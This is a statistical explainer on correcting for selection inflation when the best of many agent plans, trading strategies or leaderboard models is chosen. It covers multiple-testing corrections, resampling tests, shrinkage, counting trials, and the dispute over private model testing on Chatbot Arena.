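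This problem remains with more data. With 10,000 cases per plan, there is almost no noise, and the winner's true success rate is about 69%, nine points above the baseline. A threshold computed from the spread of scores would be 69.5%, and 56% of winners would fall short of it. A threshold computed from noise alone would be 61%.

Broken candidates cause a similar problem. If two of the 20 plans crash and score zero while the other 18 are equally good, the standard deviation of the scores rises to about 20 points and the threshold to 97%. This overstates the effect of luck, because a plan that always crashes cannot win by chance. Unusually high scores can also raise the threshold too far. Gencay planted a strategy that could see future prices, which had a Sharpe ratio of 35, and left it out of the calculation so that it would not distort the threshold for the others. Among 100 trials whose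 ratios otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.5, a single ratio of 35 would raise the threshold from about 1.3 to about 9.

The noise in a success rate follows from p₀ and n, so it doesn't need to be estimated from the trials. Some finance researchers similarly calculate the sampling variance with Lo's formula, as in *Equity Strategy Backtesting* and *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026). Most of the 545 trials recorded in the second paper had produced prediction errors and other measures instead of Sharpe ratios. With 139 days of test data, that paper's threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, far above anything its strategies achieved.

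The observed spread has the advantage of automatically reflecting any scoring errors that the plans share. When plans share errors, a noise-only threshold that counts every plan as independent will be too high.

A noise-only threshold works for testing whether any plan beats the baseline, but subtracting its luck allowance from the winner's score gives a poor forecast. In the example with unequal plans, subtracting 13 points from the average winner's 76% leaves 63%, which is below the true average of 65.5%. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, tested this kind of correction on simulated strategies. When the strategies' true Sharpe ratios followed a normal distribution, the corrected estimates were too low on average. Pav expects the method to work well only when the true differences are small compared with the noise.

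### Why 0.95 is stricter than a 5% test

Requiring a D of 0.95 is much stricter than using a test with a 5% false-positive rate, and the difference grows with the number of candidates.

An exact test uses the distribution of the best score. If all N plans are equal to the baseline and their errors are independent, the probability that they all score less than x standard errors above it is Φ(x)^N. For 20 plans, this probability is 0.95 when Φ(x) = 0.95^(1/20) = 0.9974, which gives x = 2.80. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by 20, gives almost the same answer. By contrast, to reach a D of 0.95, the winner must be 1.90 + 1.64, or about 3.55, standard errors above the baseline.

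| Candidates | Expected best, K(N) | Exact 5% test | Mark for D = 0.95 | False-positive rate at D = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.57 | 3.22 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 1.90 | 2.80 | 3.55 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 2.53 | 3.28 | 4.18 | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.88 | 4.90 | 0.05% |

The middle three columns are in standard errors. The last column gives the share of searches in which at least one plan would pass by luck when none is better than the baseline.

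The exact test and the deflated ratio set different pass marks because the best of 20 scores varies less than a single score does. A single plan's score has a standard deviation of one standard error and a 5% chance of exceeding its average by more than 1.64 standard errors. The best of 20 has a standard deviation of about 0.53 and a 5% chance of exceeding its average by more than 0.93. The exact test therefore adds 0.93 to the expected best score of 1.87, for a total of 2.80. The deflated ratio adds 1.64, for a total of 3.51, as if 1.87 were the true score of one plan chosen in advance.

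In the running example, the exact test requires 40 successes out of 50, and a D of 0.95 requires 43. A winner with 40 successes has a D of only 0.84, even though luck alone would produce such a winner in about 4% of searches. If one of the 20 plans really succeeds 80% of the time, it has a 58% chance of reaching 40 successes but only a 19% chance of reaching 43. López de Prado (2018), in *Type I and Type II Errors in Finance (Presentation Slides)*, criticises the finance literature for controlling false positives while ignoring the good strategies that strict tests reject, and the same criticism applies to a 0.95 pass mark for the deflated ratio.

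The higher mark might make sense for a company that wants evidence that a plan's true success rate is above 73%. A company that only wants to know whether any plan beats its 60% baseline should use the exact test. Finance also has tests designed for the highest Sharpe ratio, and Pav (2019) compares several of them.

For the winner at 74%, the figures were 2.8% for a plan chosen in advance, 43% for the best of 20 equal plans, and a D of 0.55. Each describes how often a score like this would occur under an assumed true success rate, so none of them is the probability that the plan is better than the baseline. Calculating that probability also requires an assumption about how much the plans' true success rates vary. If those rates are normally distributed around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a plan that scores 74% has about an 88% chance of being better than the baseline. The chance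 is zero if all the plans are equal to the baseline.

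## Multiple-testing corrections and estimates of the winner's true score

Multiple-testing corrections help a company decide whether any of its 20 plans beats the 60% baseline. They don't forecast how often the winner will succeed, which depends on how much of its lead is luck. A plan that scores 74% can fail the corrected test even when a reasonable forecast of its success rate is about 65%, because failing the test doesn't show that the plan is no better than the baseline.

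### Choosing one plan or a shortlist

The family-wise error rate is the probability of declaring at least one plan better than the baseline when it isn't. Bonferroni's correction keeps this rate below 5% by multiplying each plan's p-value by the number of plans. The correction holds however the plans' errors are related, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the errors' separate chances. For the plan that scored 74%, the p-value rises from 0.028 to 0.56.

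Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni's and is often more lenient. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Suppose m of the plans are no better than the baseline. When the method reaches the first of these, at most 20 − m plans have come before it, so the multiplier is at least m. A false positive therefore requires at least one of those m plans to have a p-value of 0.05/m or less, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

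The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the plans declared better. To hold it at 5% across 20 plans, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/20, and declares the first k plans better. This works if the plans' errors are independent or positively related, and they are usually positively related when every plan runs on the same cases. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any form of dependence. It divides each p-value limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6.

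Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, work through an example with six trading strategies, five of which would pass a single test at 5%.

| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0090 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.0496 |
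| 0.0450 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.132 |
| 0.0600 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.147 |
| Strategies that pass at 5% | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The last column follows the standard procedure, which also adjusts the largest p-value. Harvey and Liu leave that value unchanged. The same number of strategies pass either way here, but if every p-value were 0.04, all six would pass under their version and none under the standard one.

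A company that will adopt a single plan should control the family-wise error rate. Holm's method has no advantage over Bonferroni in that case, because it also multiplies the winner's p-value by 20. A company that will test a shortlist further can use Benjamini–Hochberg. If three of the 20 plans each succeed on 39 of 50 cases, each has a p-value of 0.0057. Bonferroni raises that to 0.11, so none of the three passes at the 5% level, while Benjamini–Hochberg raises it to 0.038, so all three pass. However, the 5% limit then applies to the average share of false positives across such shortlists, not to the chance that the top plan on any one list is a false positive.

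Harvey and Liu prefer to control the false discovery rate in finance, where an investor holds many strategies and can tolerate some bad ones. They would reserve control of the family-wise error rate for cases like a space mission, where one failed part is catastrophic. An agent's plan for moving a company's only copy of its customer records is closer to the space mission.

### Resampling all the plans together

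The Bonferroni correction is too strict when plans share scoring errors, as an agent's plans usually do. Halbert White's Reality Check (2000) estimates the effect of luck from the results.

The analyst puts the results in a table with a row for each case and a column for each plan, plus one for the baseline. The analyst then draws 50 rows at random with replacement, keeping every row whole, and calculates each plan's lead over the baseline in this resample. Subtracting the plan's lead in the original table leaves only noise, and the analyst records the largest of the 20 differences. After thousands of repetitions, the average of the recorded values is the lead the best plan would have by luck alone. The p-value is the share of recorded values that are at least as large as the best lead in the original table.

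Each row holds every plan's result on the same case, so plans that tend to succeed and fail together in the original table also do so in the resamples. This correlation can greatly reduce the inflation. If the errors of every pair of plans had a correlation of 0.5, luck would add about 9 points to the score of the best of 20 plans, compared with 13 if the errors were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, it would add about 4. The threshold for a 5% test falls more slowly, from 2.80 standard errors with uncorrelated errors to about 2.65 at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.2 at 0.9, because luck can still raise all the plans' scores together.

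The Reality Check becomes too strict when a search includes many poor plans, as an agent's search easily can. It subtracts each plan's own lead, which puts even clearly worse plans level with the baseline. For example, if an agent adds 80 poor plans with a true success rate of 40% to its original 20, and errors are independent, the 5% mark rises from 2.80 to 3.28 standard errors, or from about 79% to 83%, although the poor plans had almost no chance of winning. Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement, the test for superior predictive ability, leaves out plans that trail the baseline by a wide margin. With 50 cases, the cutoff is about 1.65 standard errors, which would remove roughly nine in ten of the poor plans and bring the mark back to about 2.9. Hansen also divides each plan's lead by its own standard error, so that a few very noisy plans can't dominate the maximum.

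Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, applied the Reality Check to prompt optimizers, programs that rewrite a model's instructions and keep the versions that score best. To study fairness across groups, they scored each prompt by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. On CivilComments, where the model labels online comments as toxic or not, the best of 36 prompts beat the original by 1.9 percentage points, less than the average gain of 2.7 points expected from luck alone. The best gain on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, did pass the check.

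Taking the worst group's score adds a second selection. Each group contains only part of the test data, so its score is noisier, and the best prompt's gain from luck was about three times as large on the worst group as on the whole test. The number of groups also matters. When Marchenko and Somov reassigned the same MultiNLI examples to ten random groups, significant gains fell from 17 to zero.

The worst-group score can also hide a real gain. In a test of toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, originally the lowest-scoring language, by a significant 6.1 points. German then became the lowest-scoring language, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. Tracking the group that scored worst at the start avoids this problem, because that group is fixed before the search begins.

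Four prompts produced significant gains on the initially worst group with Gemma 3 12B, the model used in the search. Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, and none of the gains replicated on either model. Two of the prompts produced significant losses. If a gain came only from selection luck, it would shrink towards zero on retesting but would not become a significant loss, so these two prompts were probably overfitted to Gemma's particular behaviour. A multiple-testing correction on the original model's results can't detect this kind of overfitting.

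### Comparing an optimizer's gain with the best of k

The Reality Check needs every candidate's result on every case, but many optimizers keep full records only for the winner. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) built a rougher comparison from the winner's results alone. They took the winner's score difference from the starting prompt on each task, subtracted the average difference, and flipped the signs at random to simulate a candidate with no real advantage. They simulated as many of these candidates as the optimizer had scored and kept the best. Repeating this 20,000 times gave the distribution of gains that luck would produce.

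They studied two optimizers: GEPA, which rewrites a prompt after reading records of its failures, and SkillOpt, which edits an instruction document that accompanies the prompt. The tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The results below, in points, are for the model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Search | Tasks | Candidates | Gain on selection set | Luck alone: median | Luck alone: 95th percentile | Held-out change |
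|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | +1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | +0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | +6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | +6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +4.4 |

The SkillOpt and GEPA searches had the same reported gain on mathematics, six points. SkillOpt scored 20 candidates on 50 tasks, so chance alone could easily have produced a gain that large. GEPA scored three candidates on 100 tasks, and its gain was the only one above the 95th percentile of gains expected by chance. It was also the only one that clearly held up on new tasks.

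The simulation treats the k candidates as independent. Successive edits of one prompt are usually similar, so the simulation probably overstates the effect of luck, and Giummarra and colleagues offer it as a diagnostic, not an acceptance rule. A later run with the model Qwen3.8-27B is another reason for caution. SkillOpt's score on its HotpotQA selection set rose from 62.0% to 77.6%, but its score on held-out questions was 3.2 points below the plain prompt's. A 15.6-point gain would be well above the range attributable to luck in the DeepSeek run. However, the plain prompt scored 82% on the held-out questions, far above the optimizer's starting score of 62% on the selection set, so the two measurements may not have been comparable.

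Giummarra and colleagues also applied Holm's method to their eight main held-out comparisons. The two GEPA gains in mathematics and the two SkillOpt losses on HotpotQA remained significant. SkillOpt's 3.6-point gain in mathematics with Qwen was no longer significant, because its p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.19.

### When the baseline is itself a winner

Selection inflation makes a new winner look too good, which can later make a better plan look worse by comparison. In the running example with unequal plans, the winner scores 76% on average and has an average true rate of 65.5%. Suppose the agent later proposes a plan with a true rate of 70% and the company tests it on the same 50 cases. If the two plans' errors are independent, the new plan should score about 70%. That is about six points below the old winner's recorded score, although the new plan's true rate is 4.5 points higher.

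Chen and Li (2026) prove in *When the Winner's Curse Protects* that this makes reusing the old results safe against false upgrades. They use an exact McNemar test, which considers only the cases where the two plans differ. Let b be the number of cases that only the new plan solves, and c the number that only the old plan solves. If the new plan is no better, each differing case favors it with a probability of at most one half, so the p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. If b is 12 and c is 4, the p-value is 0.038. The guarantee holds despite the selection of the old winner and any correlation among the candidates on a given case.

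Reusing saved results also reduces the number of new runs the test needs. If a company has 256 saved results for the old model, 256 new runs give it 256 pairs. A fresh comparison would split those runs between the two models and yield only 128 pairs. In experiments with fine-tuned language models, though, Chen and Li found no overall accuracy advantage over a fresh comparison with the same number of new runs, because the old winner's inflated score also keeps the test from detecting some real improvements.

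Their proof requires the method for producing the update to be fixed before anyone looks at the selection set. Many agent searches break this condition. If an optimizer reads the failures on those 50 cases and writes a new plan to fix them, the new plan's score is also inflated, and the old winner's inflation may no longer offset it.

### Sharpe ratio haircuts and the t > 3 hurdle

Investors have long allowed for selection by cutting a backtested Sharpe ratio in half. Harvey and Liu replace this rule of thumb with a calculation. They multiply the Sharpe ratio per period by the square root of the number of periods, which gives a t-ratio (the mean return divided by its standard error), and find its p-value. They correct the p-value for the number of tests, then work backwards to the Sharpe ratio that would give that p-value in a single test. They call the percentage reduction in the Sharpe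 ratio the haircut.

For example, an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years of monthly returns has a p-value of 0.0008. With 200 independent tests, the chance that at least one does so well by luck is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰, or about 0.15. A single test with a p-value of 0.15 would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, so the haircut is 57%.

They also apply the method to three well-known strategies. Each buys one kind of share (those that are cheap relative to earnings, those that have recently risen, or those with low risk) and bets against the opposite kind.

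| Strategy | Annual Sharpe ratio | t-ratio | Haircut, 10 tests | Haircut, 50 tests | Haircut, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap shares | 0.43 | 2.99 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Recent winners | 0.67 | 4.70 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Low-risk shares | 0.78 | 7.29 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

Harvey and Liu conclude that halving is too harsh for high Sharpe ratios and too lenient for low ones. The length of the history matters just as much, because the haircut depends on the t-ratio. Correcting for 100 tests cuts the low-risk strategy's Sharpe ratio of 0.78 by only 9%, because its t-ratio reflects nearly 90 years of returns. The earlier strategy had almost the same Sharpe ratio but only 20 years of returns.

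A haircut Sharpe ratio restates the strength of the evidence on a familiar scale, but it doesn't estimate what the strategy will earn. The same calculation for the plan that scored 74% gives a corrected p-value of 0.43 and a "haircut" success rate of about 61%, though a reasonable forecast for that plan can be several points higher.

The method also works in reverse, to set a minimum return before anyone runs a test. For 300 tests, Harvey and Liu calculate minimums that correspond to t-ratios of about 3.3 when they control the false discovery rate and 3.8 with Bonferroni, compared with 1.96 for a single test. With Heqing Zhu, they counted at least 316 factors that researchers had tested as explanations of share returns, and proposed that a newly claimed factor should have a t-ratio above 3.

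Like a pass mark of 0.95 for the deflated Sharpe ratio, such hurdles discard real effects. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-ratio of 2.24 after 20 years, with a 61% chance of exceeding 1.96 but only a 22% chance of exceeding 3. Suppose researchers test 1,000 strategies, of which 100 are this good and 900 are worthless. About 61 good strategies and 22 worthless ones would pass a hurdle of 1.96. Raising the hurdle to 3 would leave about 22 good ones and one worthless one, removing 21 worthless strategies but also 39 good ones.

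Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the plans that pass. An investor who puts money straight into every passing strategy may want the strict hurdle. A company that can run 200 more simulated cases on each promising plan for a few dollars loses little by letting some bad plans through, whereas a good plan it rejects early gets no further testing.

### Shrinking the winner's score

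A forecast of the winner's true score has to separate its real lead from luck. Let the plans' true success rates have mean m and variance τ², and let testing add independent noise with variance σ². The best straight-line forecast of a plan's true rate θ from its score S has a slope equal to the covariance of θ and S divided by the variance of S. Because S is θ plus unrelated noise, the covariance is τ² and the variance of S is τ² + σ². Therefore

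forecast = m + λ(S − m), where λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This λ is the reliability of the scores, which is 0.34 in the example with unequal plans. A plan that scores 74% is 14 points above the mean, so its forecast is 60 + 0.34 × 14, or about 65%.

The shrinkage formula doesn't include the number of plans. If the true rates and the noise are both normally distributed, 65% is the average true rate of all plans that score 74%, whether or not they win. Anyone who knows all 20 scores already knows which plan won, so winning adds no information. A deflation threshold rises with every extra trial, but a shrunken forecast changes only if the extra trials change the estimates of m and τ.

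The forecast's accuracy depends on the estimates of m and τ². The usual method, empirical Bayes, estimates m as the average score and τ² as the variance of the scores minus the variance expected from noise. In the example, the scores should have a variance of about 73 and the noise 48, which leaves 25 for τ². But with only 20 plans, that estimate has a standard error of about 24. One search in seven would give an estimate of zero or less, and the forecast for the winner would then be the average score of 60%. An estimate one standard error too high would give a forecast of 67%.

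Shrinkage also fails if the candidates don't belong to one population. In the earlier example with two crashed plans and 18 equally good ones, the crashes lower the average to 54% and make the true differences look large, so λ rises to almost 0.9. The forecast for a plan that scores 74% is then about 72%, which still includes nearly all of its luck. It is better to remove crashed plans before estimating τ.

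### Allowing for the runner-up

*Inference on Winners*, by Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, presents a method that makes no assumption about how the true scores are distributed. As *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains, the winner must have beaten the runner-up, so given the runner-up's score, the winner's score follows a normal curve cut off below that score. The estimate is the true score that would put the observed result at the median of this truncated curve.

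The estimate depends heavily on the size of the lead. Suppose the winner scores 74% with a standard error of 6.9 points, and the plans' errors are independent. If the runner-up scored 66%, the estimate is about 72%, because a plan with a much lower true score would be unlikely to win by eight points. If the runner-up scored 72%, the estimate falls to 59%.

Close contests also make the confidence interval extremely wide. With a runner-up at 72%, the lower end of the winner's 95% interval is below zero, which is impossible for a success rate. Andrews and his co-authors therefore also calculate a cautious interval that covers all 20 plans at once, about 49% to 99% in this example, and require the winner's interval to stay inside it. The combined method is valid but gives little information about a plan that won by a single case.

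In simulations by Berman and colleagues, this hybrid interval was often wider than necessary when outcomes were normally distributed. With success-or-failure outcomes and small samples, it contained the true value less often than it should. They recommend an alternative based on empirical likelihood, which reweights the observed outcomes instead of assuming a normal distribution.

### Three meanings of the winner's curse

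Researchers who correct for the winner's curse don't always mean the same error. Berman and colleagues distinguish selection inflation, the gap between the winner's score and the true value of the best option, and regret, which is their term for selection loss. If S_w is the winner's score, θ_w its true value and θ_b the true value of the best option,

(S_w − θ_w) − (S_w − θ_b) = θ_b − θ_w.

In the example with unequal plans, the averages are 10.5, 6.6 and 3.9 points. Researchers simulated experiments with two options to see which method did best on each.

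| Quantity | Average in the example | Options equal | Small or moderate difference | Large difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's score minus its own true value | 10.5 points | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
| Winner's score minus the best option's true value | 6.6 points | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| Regret | 3.9 points | Always zero | No correction | No correction |

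The first two rows show which method left the smallest average error. Cross-fitting chooses a winner on one half of the data and scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. The bootstrap resamples the data to estimate how much the winner's score is inflated. Neither method can reduce regret, so it is best to choose a plan using all the data. Cross-fitting would increase regret if the company also used the half-sized samples to choose a plan.

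A "large" difference here is 0.8 standard deviations of an individual outcome, or almost 40 percentage points for success rates near 60%. Plans from one agent will rarely differ that much, so a company that tests each plan on a few dozen cases will probably need a correction.

Correcting an estimate to remove its average error usually makes it vary more from one sample to the next. Berman and colleagues also modelled a website-testing platform on which 82% of the variations had no effect. When there were few variations, cross-fitting had the smallest average error, but shrinkage had the smallest squared error, which also counts variability. With up to ten variations, bootstrap corrections outperformed shrinkage. The platform resembles an agent's search more closely than the two-option experiments do, although its 5,700 visitors per experiment are many more samples than most agent evaluations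 can collect.

### Correcting a whole leaderboard

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) develops a correction for public leaderboards, which rank many AI systems on the same tasks. Its Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (RULER) estimates how much luck contributes to the score at each rank. The paper's main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests systems on 500 real software problems. In February 2026, the leaderboard listed 173 systems, two of which tied for first at 79.2%.

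RULER uses an m-out-of-N bootstrap, in which N is the number of tasks and m is a smaller number of tasks in each resample.

1. Arrange the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each system.
2. Draw m rows at random with replacement, keeping each row whole. The default m is N to the power 0.9, which gives 268 of the 500 tasks.
3. Rank all the systems by their scores on these 268 tasks.
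4. Take the system in first place and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score in the resample.
5. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
6. Multiply the average by √(m/N), here 0.73, because smaller samples are noisier. The result is the estimated inflation of the top score.

The same steps apply to second place, third place and so on. The estimated inflation for first place was 1.12 points. Because two systems tied for first, Xu and colleagues averaged the estimates for first and second place, which gave 0.90 points and an adjusted score of 78.3%. If all 173 systems had been equally good and their errors independent, the inflation would have been about five points. The estimate is much smaller because most systems were clearly worse than the leaders and similar systems tend to fail on the same tasks.

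An ordinary bootstrap, which would draw a full 500 tasks each time, corrects too little when systems are nearly tied. The leader's lucky margin in the original table carries over into the resamples, so the same system keeps winning. Drawing fewer tasks makes random variation larger relative to that margin, so other systems win more often. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. RULER's bootstrap removed 85% of this error, and the ordinary bootstrap removed 68%.

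Shrinkage removed only 22%. Xu and colleagues had fitted one distribution to all 173 systems, whose scores vary widely, and this probably had the same effect as the crashed plans in the earlier example. A wide spread across the whole leaderboard makes scores look very reliable, even if the leaders are almost tied.

To test the method on real results, Xu and colleagues randomly split the tasks of each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times. They ranked the systems on one half and rescored the winner on the other. The average size of the error was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. These figures are for half-sized benchmarks, where the inflation is about 1.4 times as large as on the full ones.

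Some of the corrections behind these averages were poor. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high and the correction removed only 4.6. On the airline tasks of Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, the score was 4.4 points too high and the correction removed 5.9. Both benchmarks have only 50 tasks, as in the running example. RULER can also overcorrect when one system is clearly ahead. In a simulation of two systems with true rates of 50% and 60%, the winner's score was inflated by less than 0.01 points, but the average correction was 0.18 points.

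The ranking was also uncertain across the resamples. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-place system came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues found the range of ranks that covered the middle 80% of each system's results, and grouped systems whose ranges overlapped. The leading group contained 13 of the 173 systems, but its size depended on the method's settings. It grew to 29 with 99% ranges and shrank to four when tasks from the same software project varied together, while the inflation estimate hardly changed.

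New records on this leaderboard often beat the previous record by less than the estimated inflation. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were below 0.90 points. Reducing the expected inflation to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks, five times as many as the benchmark has.

RULER can correct only for selection among the systems in the table. If a team tried ten versions of its agent and submitted the best, the table has no columns for the other nine, so RULER can't resample them, and the adjusted score still includes the luck from picking the best of ten.

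## Counting the trials behind a result

A winning score does not show how many candidates were tried. *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods* (López de Prado and Lewis, 2018) calls the number of trials and the spread of their scores "meta-research variables" because they describe the research process and cannot be estimated from the selected strategy. The paper adds that researchers often hide these two numbers or never record them.

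### What counts as a trial

Each distinct candidate whose score could have influenced the final choice counts as a trial. This includes a candidate that scored badly, because it would have been the reported plan if it had scored well. Ideas that nobody scored don't count. Some cases are less obvious.

Running the same plan again with a new random seed does not add a trial if the developer reports the average of the runs. Averaging makes each score less noisy, which reduces the inflation, but 20 plans run five times each are still 20 trials. If the developer reports the best run instead, each run counts as a trial because the developer has selected among them. If the runs' errors are independent, the best of five runs of one plan on 50 cases will overstate its success rate by about 8 percentage points. Using the number of seeds as N can undercount the trials. If an agent picks the best of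 100 plans on 50 cases and the developer's report mentions only three seeds, a correction with N = 3 would subtract about 6 points when it should subtract about 17.

Near-duplicate plans count as separate trials, but each adds less chance of a lucky result than an unrelated plan would, so counting them in full makes the correction too strict. The trading search in *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) rejects exact copies before scoring them and counts everything else. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a stricter system that also rejects a proposal if it only changes one number in an earlier idea, so a budget of 50 trials covers 50 distinct ideas.

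Many searches drop weak candidates before scoring them fully. Suppose an agent screens 100 equally good plans on 10 cases, keeps the best 20, and runs those on 40 more. The winner's score over all 50 cases will be about 16 points too high. The error would be about 13 points if the search had started with only 20 plans, and 17 if it had tested all 100 on every case. The 80 discarded plans count as trials because the final score includes the screening results, where the survivors did well by luck. Scoring the 20 survivors on 50 new cases instead would reduce the error to 13 points.

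Plans that an agent considers and rejects in its hidden reasoning are not trials if the agent had no score for them. An agent that thinks of 1,000 plans and scores 20 has run 20 trials, because rejecting a plan without looking at the selection set cannot favor plans that are lucky on it. Proposals that fail a validity check are not trials either. In Gencay's hundred-candidate searches, 99 of GPT-4.1's proposals and 80 of Claude Sonnet 5's were valid, and the system never backtested the rest. But an agent that can run code may test a plan on the selection cases before submitting it, and that test is a trial even if no one sees it.

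Prompts the developer tried also count as trials if the developer judged them on the same cases. Ten prompts that each start a 20-plan search make 200 trials, which raises the inflation of the best plan from 13 points to 19. The agent's log would contain only the last 20 trials.

Whether other teams' trials count depends on how the reader found the result. A team that tests one plan on a public benchmark has run one trial. If 20 teams each do this and a company adopts the plan at the top of the leaderboard, the company has selected the best of 20. A team that starts from another team's published winning plan also inherits some of that plan's luck on the benchmark, so it should add the earlier trials to its own count.

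### How often researchers report the count

*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models. Zhang fixed the list of papers, the questions, the analysis script and five hypotheses before starting. Of the 91 papers, 75 included a trading test.

| What the paper reports about its search | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39 | 52% |
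| Mentions the issue but gives no count | 6 | 8% |
| A count of repeated seeds | 13 | 17% |
| A count of candidates or configurations | 10 | 13% |
| A result adjusted for multiple testing | 7 | 9% |

Zhang predicted that fewer than 10% of papers would report a count or an adjusted result. The actual share was 40%, or 23% without the papers that counted only seeds.

Zhang proposes that every such paper report six things:

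1. the dates of the test window and the number of assets;
2. the main model, its training cutoff, and whether the test falls after that cutoff;
3. the trading costs assumed, and the cost at which the profit disappears;
4. the number of strategies, prompts or configurations searched;
5. a statistic adjusted for that number, such as the deflated Sharpe ratio or the Reality Check;
6. a comparison with a benchmark or with a no-skill strategy of matching composition.

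These would be a large improvement, but a reader could not recompute the fifth item from the other five. The deflated Sharpe ratio also requires the spread of the trials' scores, and the Reality Check requires every candidate's returns.

The audit covers one curated collection, mostly preprints from 2024 to 2026, so its percentages may not hold for the wider literature. Language models coded the papers and had to support each answer with a quotation. A script confirmed that each quotation was in the paper, but not that the models had interpreted it correctly. A second, blind coder agreed on the search question for 16 of 18 papers. At that rate of disagreement, about eight of the 75 papers could be in the wrong row, which is more than the number with an adjusted result. Zhang separated seeds from candidates only after seeing the results and sells research tools in this field, but has released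 the codes and quotations for others to check.

An adjusted result may still rest on an incomplete trial history. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals from language models, calculates a deflated Sharpe ratio using the variance of seven rules for selling shares. Only those trials could still be rerun, although the documented trials had also varied the buying rules. If the missing trials varied more than these seven, the threshold is too low. *QuantCortex* (2026), which audits backtests, is more cautious when the trial history is incomplete, reporting ordinary intervals and stating that they apply only to the strategies in the study.

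A reader who doesn't know N can estimate how many trials it would take for luck to explain the score. In Zhang's audit, the median test window was 12 months, and the median Sharpe ratio among the 13 papers that featured one prominently was 2.0. Over 12 months, the best of about 27 independent strategies with no skill would reach a ratio of 2.0 on average, and an agent can run that many backtests in under an hour.

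### Privately tested models on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model there and published only the score of the version they released. It identified 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that process images.

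To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, the best score kept rising as a company tested more versions, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

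Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It said the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that its own analysis put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also objected that the margins of error on the identical copies' scores overlapped. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, adds that some private versions really are better than others, and that helping a company find the best one is part of a benchmark's job.

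The note is right that the simulation mixes real differences with luck. The objection about margins of error is weaker, because ordinary noise is enough to inflate the best score. The margins on the two copies were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 21 points too high. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 models implies a standard error of about 5. Both estimates can be correct, since a model with four times as many votes has half the standard error.

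The bias fades slowly if the rating pools old and new votes, though Arena also argued that it disappears as new votes arrive. Arena said that it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Pooling those 2,000 votes with 3,000 earlier ones would leave about 7 of the 11 points of inflation. A rating based only on the fresh votes would have no selection inflation.

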